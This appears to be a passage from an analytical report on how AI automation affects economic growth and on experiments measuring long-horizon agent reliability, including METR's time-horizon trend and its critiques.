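Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

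(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, just as each car needs one engine and extra engines don't produce more cars. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

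These results seem to contradict the 1/(1 − f) rule, under which automating a third of a job raises output by half. The difference is what happens to the people. In a single job, the worker's freed hours go straight to the remaining tasks. In the calculation for the whole economy, everyone stays put, so displaced programmers do not become nurses or electricians. If they do move, and if all tasks are alike and use only labor, the exponent in Jones and Tonetti's model becomes 1/(1 − σ). With σ at zero, this is the 1/(1 − f) rule. The assumptions make an enormous difference:

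| Share of work automated | People move, fixed proportions (σ = 0) | People move, σ = 0.3 | Nobody moves, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 7.2 times |

The largest figures leave out land, materials and everything else that might run short. But even the smaller ones show that much depends on how quickly people can change jobs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, lets users assume either that workers move freely between jobs, which is the default, or that they can't move at all. Real economies lie in between, since programmers can more easily become software testers than surgeons.

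The value of σ matters just as much. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating a third of GDP would more than triple output even if no workers moved. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because most studies find that machines and labor substitute poorly for each other. They also note that the share of income going to computers in US business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if cheap computing made other things the scarce part of production. It is reasonable evidence about past computers, which could not take over most of the tasks around them. An AI that can do those tasks removes bottlenecks, so the past value of σ is weak evidence of how many will remain.

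Jones and Tonetti also simulated a gradual process in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines continue to improve relative to people at their average rate in US business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this faster scenario, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

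### Removing bottlenecks and working around them

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can take over the next bottleneck too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will happen earlier than Jones's scenarios allow, bringing growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The more of a job AI does, the stronger the incentive to automate the rest. Automating another 5% of the job raises output by 11% when AI already does half of it, but doubles output when AI does 90%, so companies will pay much more for it at that stage.

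*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect every bottleneck to fall eventually. In its model, the data useful for each task eventually grow in step with the data for all tasks combined. Machine productivity then rises without limit on every task, and labor's share of income cannot stay above zero forever. But the proof gives no date for this. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

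Some bottlenecks have little to do with ability. If a law requires a licensed doctor to approve a prescription, a better AI model will not remove the delay until lawmakers change the rule. Scarce computing power might limit AI research in a similar way.

Companies can sometimes redesign a process so that a bottleneck matters less. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a series of steps that AI can do without a human check until the end. The worker retries the whole chain until it succeeds. If checking the last step takes time t, and AI completes the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

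t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

In one of their examples, a worker needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time to do three steps by hand, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the company considers each step separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 35.4 units. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the final result, which takes 4 units per attempt, the job takes 15.6. The company should let AI do the middle step even though it usually fails, because stopping for a person to do it would take longer than the retries.

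A smooth improvement in AI can abruptly change how people work. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues assume that AI succeeds with probability α on an easy step and α¹¹ on a hard one. Below α = 0.5, the worker does both steps, which takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the time falls slowly to a little over 10. Above 0.92, it is worth giving both steps to AI, and the time falls to 4 as α approaches 1. The time falls continuously, but a small gain in α just above 0.92 saves almost 30 times as much time as the same gain just below it.

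The model optimistically assumes that the worker can always recognize a correct final result, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. For example, a mistaken assumption early in a financial analysis may be hard to spot in the finished report. Automatic tests partway through a long task would help catch such errors.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this pattern in existing data. The steps that people give to AI tend to follow one another, and people are more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when they also give it the neighboring steps. AI also does less of the work when the steps it is good at are scattered. These findings fit the theory, but a language model determined the order of many of the steps, and the data do not show companies reorganizing as AI crosses a threshold.

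*Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment, tested whether companies know how to reorganize their work around AI. According to Harvard D^3, all 515 startups received access to AI models and technical training, and a randomly chosen group also received case studies of firms that had done so. That group found 44% more uses for AI. Access to a capable model was therefore not enough for companies to find the best ways to use it, which counts against the idea that an AI remote worker would need no special integration. But these startups were using tools that someone had to fit into the work, and a system that could find its own uses might avoid much of the problem.

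### Observations that would separate the two readings

Both sides expect large gains in output per worker once AI does nearly all of a job, so the evidence that could settle the argument is how much of the job AI was doing before the jump. In a job with ten equal parts, if AI takes over the parts one at a time, the first raises output per worker by 11%, the fifth by 20%, and the ninth by 100%. But if nine parts all depend on one missing skill, such as remembering last week's work, output per worker stays flat until AI gains that skill and then rises tenfold.

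Aschenbrenner's argument predicts that a single new ability will cause large gains in many jobs where AI previously did little. The bottleneck argument, by contrast, predicts large gains only where AI already does most of the work. Elsewhere, adding one skill will mainly move the delay to review, approval or physical work. To test these predictions, researchers need records of how workers spend their time before and after they adopt a new system. Gans recommends collecting these records, job advertisements for new specialist roles, and measures of the quality of the remaining tasks.

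Companies that ignored earlier AI systems would provide another test. If an AI remote worker needs no special integration, these companies should gain from it about as quickly as competitors that spent years reorganizing. If the gains depend on redesigning the work, the late adopters should lag behind even with the same AI.

Pay is harder to interpret. Rising wages for people who do the remaining tasks would fit the bottleneck argument, but Gans warns that wages become less predictable once employers believe they can automate the whole job. National growth figures may be even less helpful. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth is almost the same over the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

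## Controlled experiments on execution, planning, tools and memory

According to the overhang argument, supplying one missing part can let an agent use much more of the ability it already has. Researchers can test this on a small scale by changing one part of an agent, such as its memory or the way it plans, and keeping everything else the same. The difference in results indicates how much that part was limiting the agent's performance, at least on the tasks in the experiment.

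### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested execution by itself. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because they supplied both the knowledge (the list) and the plan (the order of the words), the model could fail only in execution.

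All except the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but errors soon followed. Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model in Zhao's experiment, did best of the seven models, yet it had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

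Accuracy also fell as the turns went by, possibly because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong sums, the most likely continuation may be another wrong sum.

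Making the models bigger solved only the problem of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. This effect, self-conditioning, disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Versions of Qwen3 that did so were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong.

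One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Hiding old turns also helped a model that did not reason, which fits the second explanation. Hiding them does no harm here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs, whereas an agent repairing a large program may need a detail from several hours earlier.

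In another test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number of additions each could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which answers immediately, could not complete four, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons first, completed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If every addition was equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

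Reasoning therefore let the model complete a task at least 25 times longer, without adding any knowledge or improving the plan. But adding reasoning was a substantial change, because R1 had extra training and a model that reasons uses much more computing power for each answer.

Those scores are for models from 2025. Models from late 2026 attempt much harder multi-step tasks, and their errors still compound. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments that an agent must pass in order. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, those rates compound to 47% and 16%. On 29 of the 90 tasks that all six models tried, every model failed.

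Newer models waste fewer steps. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one group of tasks in a median of 37 steps, against 67 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some repeats are useful, such as running a test again after a repair, but repeating failed actions was one of the most common faults that Kwa and colleagues found in GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show what caused the improvement.

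Small differences in per-step accuracy can also change which model uses less energy. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a small model gets 95% of steps right, a large one gets 99% right, and the small one uses a tenth as much energy per step. On a 20-step task, the small model needs 2.8 attempts per success and the large one needs 1.2, so the small one still uses about a quarter as much energy. On tasks of more than 56 steps, the small model uses more energy than the large one.

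Siraj and Barbati tested this idea with 15 open models on two kinds of synthetic agent task. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion parameters. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per completed task as one with 8 billion.

### Voting on every step

Several copies of a model can also vote, which stops some errors before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so six disks take 63 moves and 20 take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the best reasoning models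 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

The system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the last move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one reply is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next step.

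Suppose that each copy is right with probability p, that the copies err independently, and that all the wrong copies give the same answer, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The formula comes from a symmetry. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, which multiplies its probability by ((1 − p) / p)^k. If p is 99%, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

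| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

For this kind of task, raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the chance of a perfect run from one in three to near certainty. The system needs only about a third more votes, roughly four per move instead of three. Adding another vote to the lead would allow a task about 99 times as long. Even a model that got only 90% of moves right would have a 98% chance of a perfect run with a lead of eight.

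For the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that does not reason before answering and gets roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. With a required lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Most work does not meet the conditions for this. The researchers had divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy, and the replies were short enough for a program to compare exactly. Two good drafts of a report would not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle without AI, but they were testing how reliably models execute a plan.

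Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time on some step and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of getting that step right to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. One such step in a million-step run would probably make the whole run fail.

Errors must also be largely independent. Some moves caused far more errors than others for no apparent reason, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Long, rambling replies were wrong about 10% of the time, so the system discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. After this change, the first two votes on a move were less often both wrong.

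Voting helped much less in the running-sum test. When Gemma3 12B answered without reasoning, a majority vote at each turn raised accuracy only slightly, far less than using the same number of tokens for reasoning. This is probably because all the votes are based on the same record of earlier answers, so mistakes in it can make many votes wrong at once. MAKER avoids this by including only the last move and the current position in each call.

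### Loops, tools and scaffolds

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two parts of a scaffold, the loop and the storage, without giving the models a calculator. The models had to work out 1,300 arithmetic expressions with one to 30 operations each. In one version, a model received the whole expression and could reason about it within a single reply.

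In the other version, one call chose the next operation, a second call carried it out, and a simple program wrote the result back into the stored expression. The program did no arithmetic and did not indicate whether a result was right.

At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 23 for Llama 3.1 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because every extra call is another chance to fail. Over the whole test, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126, but failures from breaking the required format or running out of space rose from 11 to 90.

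Of the 126 remaining mathematical failures, 66 were wrong sums that a calculator could have prevented. In the other 60, the model did the operations in the wrong order, which a calculator would not have fixed.

Scaffolds also help much stronger models on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event has to set off the next. When Anthropic's Fable 5.1 worked alone, its score fell sharply at around five stages. Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, the score fell more gradually, but at 13 stages it was about a fifth of its score on short chains. GPT-6 Astra inside Codex held up best. These scaffolds let a model run its code, read error messages and use more computing power, so the comparison does not show which of these produced the gain.

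### Memory and self-checking

Simple note-taking has sometimes made agents worse at long tasks, although notes ought to help. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times in an ordinary loop and three times with a notepad, whose full contents the scaffold pasted into every later prompt. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, no model's average score improved with the notepad.

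Khanal and colleagues conclude that the notepad hurt six of the ten models. Two of those six lost only 0.03 on a scale from zero to one, no more than the loss for a model that the researchers classed as unaffected. The losses were much larger for Kimi K2.5, which fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small 3.2, which fell from 0.71 to 0.58.

The notes were probably redundant because the prompt still contained the record of the task. The notepad also used up space and steps, and each run had a limit of 70 steps and 120,000 tokens of input. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about notes that replace a record too long to fit in the prompt.

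*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) comes closer to that case. It puts agents through simulated multi-stage research projects. In the longest ones, an agent can see only about the last stage and a half of its work and has a notebook barely large enough for a summary. Later questions cover early facts that the agent can no longer measure. On 14 shorter projects of eight stages each, a strong model solved eight and a reference solver solved 13. Early trials with 12 to 20 stages suggest that strong models still have the most room to improve on projects that depend on memory and planning.

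*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) compared memory with self-checking in ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out elementary science experiments. The memory module stored short accounts of earlier attempts and retrieved them when the agent got stuck or needed a plan, a simple form of learning on the job. The self-checking module compared each proposed action with the actions the game currently allowed, and asked a second model, the critic, for advice when the agent was going in circles.

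| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Average score on long tasks (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.0% | 50.9 |
| With memory | 26.9% | 47.8 |
| With self-checking | 41.3% | 61.6 |
| With both | 43.2% | 61.7 |

Memory alone raised the overall score slightly but lowered it on tasks that need more than 50 steps. Self-checking helped on tasks of every length, and most of its benefit seems to have come from a simple filter. In an average attempt, the self-checking module blocked 20 actions, mostly because the game did not allow them, and called the critic 1.35 times. Too much advice can interrupt an attempt that is going well, and the overall score fell from 64.3 to 53.0 when the limit on critic calls rose from three to six.

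The filter needs a complete list of allowed actions, which is available in a game but not in office work. The planner and critic also ran on a small 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model would probably propose fewer impossible actions.

The same experiment provides a small test of whether improvements multiply, as they do in the O-ring model. The completion rate would have risen by 20.3 percentage points if the separate gains from memory and self-checking had added together, and by 22.4 points if they had multiplied. With both modules, it rose by 19.2 points. Each version had at most 271 attempts, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the two modules made each other more valuable.

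### Planning ahead

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an agent to plan. The agent can choose one action, look at the result and then choose the next, or it can write out the whole plan first and rethink only if something goes wrong. Planning one action at a time takes more calls to the model, but the agent can use everything that has happened so far in each decision.

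In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model was less accurate when asked for the next three actions than when asked for only the next one. This is expected, since the right third action may depend on a result the model has not yet seen. As the record of the task grew, the Gemini 2.5 models planned best early on and then got worse, while GPT-5 planned best around the middle, when it had more information to work with.

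A separate planning stage may add little to a strong model. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested a general-purpose model that carried out tasks by choosing actions from its observations. An extra call that first divided each task into subtasks took more time and did not improve performance, presumably because the model was already planning as it acted. In the same study, a medium amount of reasoning worked better than a large amount, and deleting old observations saved time while leaving performance about the same.

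This fits the failures that Kwa and colleagues classified, few of which came from poor planning. But a plan matters more when an early decision limits later ones. The long projects in *Openhagen Worlds* have one budget for all their stages, so an agent that spends too much at the start cannot make up for it later.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents can improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the members worked separately and a program combined their results. The other three used a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

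| Tasks | Success of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read a company's official filings, a second can follow the news, and a third can study the company's operations. A coordinator can then combine their findings. With this arrangement, the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

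Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used computing that a single agent would have spent on the task.

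Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their results only weakly support this rule. On office tasks, the best team did slightly better than single agents, even though single agents were already well above 45%. The best team gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents were well below 45%. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. On software repair, each combination of model and team design was tested on only 20 tasks, so the smaller losses there may be due to chance.

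Kim and colleagues also report that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

Equal budgets make this a fair test for a user with a fixed amount to spend, but a poor guide to the large agent teams that developers now use in mathematics, where the aim is to solve a problem at all and the team can use far more computing than one agent would. Another limitation is that the best models in the experiment were from 2025.

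### From artificial tasks to open-ended work

The changes that helped most kept errors from affecting later steps. Reasoning before answering, voting on each move and blocking impossible actions all did this. Notes, separate plans and additional advice mainly gave the model more text to process, and brought small gains or losses. This ranking is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks, and most of those on memory and loops used small or fairly old models.

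The methods with the largest gains were also tested on tasks where, unusually, a program could recognize the correct answer at each step. A running sum has one correct total, and the puzzle had one correct next move under the agreed strategy. Open-ended work often has several good answers. An engineer might speed up a slow website by rewriting the code, adding a server or removing a feature, and agents voting on what to do might split three ways even though all three options would work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

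They also looked for self-conditioning in records of agents' failures on more realistic tests. Something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The effect therefore seems to occur outside running sums, although deciding which failures fit the pattern takes judgment.

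The effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, average scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so an experiment on only one of them would give a misleading estimate of how much length matters in general.

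Some steps also matter more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's workspace. If the other 97 actions were all correct, the agent's step accuracy was 99%, even though one of the two actions with outside effects was wrong.

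## What repeated testing shows about steady growth and jumps

Changing one part of an agent shows how much that part matters. To measure how fast agents are improving, researchers give the same tasks to successive models over several years. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind.

### How METR builds its trend

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were software tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as telling from four file names which file contains a list of commands. Another 97 took between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, took 56 minutes. The last seven were machine learning research problems that METR rated at eight hours each.

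METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks.

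Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A curve fitted to these results gives the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

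In March 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. With o3 included, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than the horizon of any one model because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon but leave the slope almost unchanged.

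### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay well above the trend line and suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196. The 131-day estimate was just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR was remeasuring existing models, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

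*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, describes it as a change from growth of about 3.3 times a year to about ten times a year. The post also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A developer can increase the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning tenfold only while that is a small part of its budget.

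The slowdown had not happened by November 20, 2026, when METR published its next update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That rate is again growth of about ten times a year.

The horizons of individual models suggest a similar pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If the best models reached 40 hours within another year, the horizon doubled about every four months in both periods. This pace is approximate because METR changed its tasks during this time.

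Whether this is a jump depends on the comparison. Cotra calculated that at the old rate, the longest horizon would have been somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and the best models now exceed twice that. But the gap opened gradually. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 and stays there, the horizon is about three times as long as the old trend predicts after one year and about nine times as long after two, even if no single model improves suddenly. METR's results therefore look like a faster steady trend that began around 2024.

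Repeated tests can't rule out small jumps, however. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to 6.4 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months to 8.1. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both of those figures, so the estimate doesn't establish that there was a jump. METR had few very long tasks and had guessed the human times for many of them. Opus 4.6 also solved so much of the test that the results barely showed where its success rate fell to one half.

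In May 2026, METR labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer, which extends the range but makes METR rely more on estimated times.

The data also can't show whether the growth will stay steady. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the later data, and they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

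### Errors in the yardstick

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, though the estimate often comes from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92 hours.

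Such an error doesn't change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress at the current pace. An error of that size matters a great deal to a company that wants to know whether an agent can do a certain job today, but much less to someone asking when it will be able to.

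METR also leaves failed attempts out of its human completion times, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. If half the people who try a task give up, the average time of those who finish understates how hard the task is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data.

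*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that few tasks fall in some important ranges of length, so a handful of results can decide a model's horizon. It also argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the shape of the fitted curve, because any model that solves one more task will appear to continue the trend. The author could work out a model's horizon from its overall accuracy alone.

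This is partly right. Suppose a test has 20 tasks between one and two hours long, 20 between two and four, and so on. Solving 20 more tasks then roughly doubles the horizon, so steady gains in accuracy produce exponential growth in the horizon. But the curve does not determine how long models take to solve the next 20. If no model had solved any new tasks in 2026, the horizon would have stayed where it was. The post's other objection, that developers deliberately improve their models on this kind of task, is harder to dismiss.

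The trend also differs between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months for programming, science questions and math contests. For self-driving cars, the rate was only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any area METR examined, but differences in speed compound. Over five years, a measure that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

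### Judgment without quick feedback

METR's November update also included work that no program can quickly grade. METR's staff found that none of the model-designed tests were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are getting better at designing tests, however. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at this a year ago and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The two results are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. But a few verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

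Kwa and colleagues had looked for a similar weakness in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both. This is some evidence that the gap between messy and tidy work is not widening. The experiment was not conclusive, though, because a program graded even the messiest tasks.

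The grading method makes a large difference by itself. METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when graders look at the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Ramez Naam's comparison with company records suggests the same. At 80% success, Naam estimates that METR-based time horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

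### Accuracy and consistency

A user who hands over a task every day needs an agent that succeeds every day. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures this by repeating tasks, rewording the instructions and introducing technical faults. It covers 15 agents on GAIA's general research questions and τ-bench's simulated customer service tasks.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved a little. Reliability rose moderately on highly structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. The newest models in the tracker, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark. The results stop before GPT-6, so we can't tell from them whether reliability has caught up with accuracy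 in the latest agents.

The gap is partly a result of how Princeton defines consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an agent's chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 90%, the agent becomes far more useful, but its score is 0.64 both before and after.

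In the tracker's own figures, consistency tends to fall and then recover as accuracy rises. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes. The ten agents with accuracies between 28% and 71% score between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four most accurate, at 75% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87. Two years of slow progress in consistency therefore do not mean that it will keep improving slowly.

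Consistency still matters when two agents are equally accurate. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, and another has an 80% chance of solving any task. If each agent tries every task three times, the first succeeds all three times on 80% of tasks, and the second on about 51%. The first is also easier to manage, because its user can learn which tasks it fails and do those without it.

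Other results in the tracker do not have this problem of definition. Agents' stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but agents have not become reliably better at telling which tasks they will fail. They cope well with technical faults, but some do worse when a user rewords a request. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds are still the most common rule violation.

METR's data are only weak evidence that reliability is keeping up, so they do not clearly contradict Princeton's. In METR's original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. But METR points out that the two horizons are not independent. Each model's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on hard tasks also affect the estimate of the 80% horizon.

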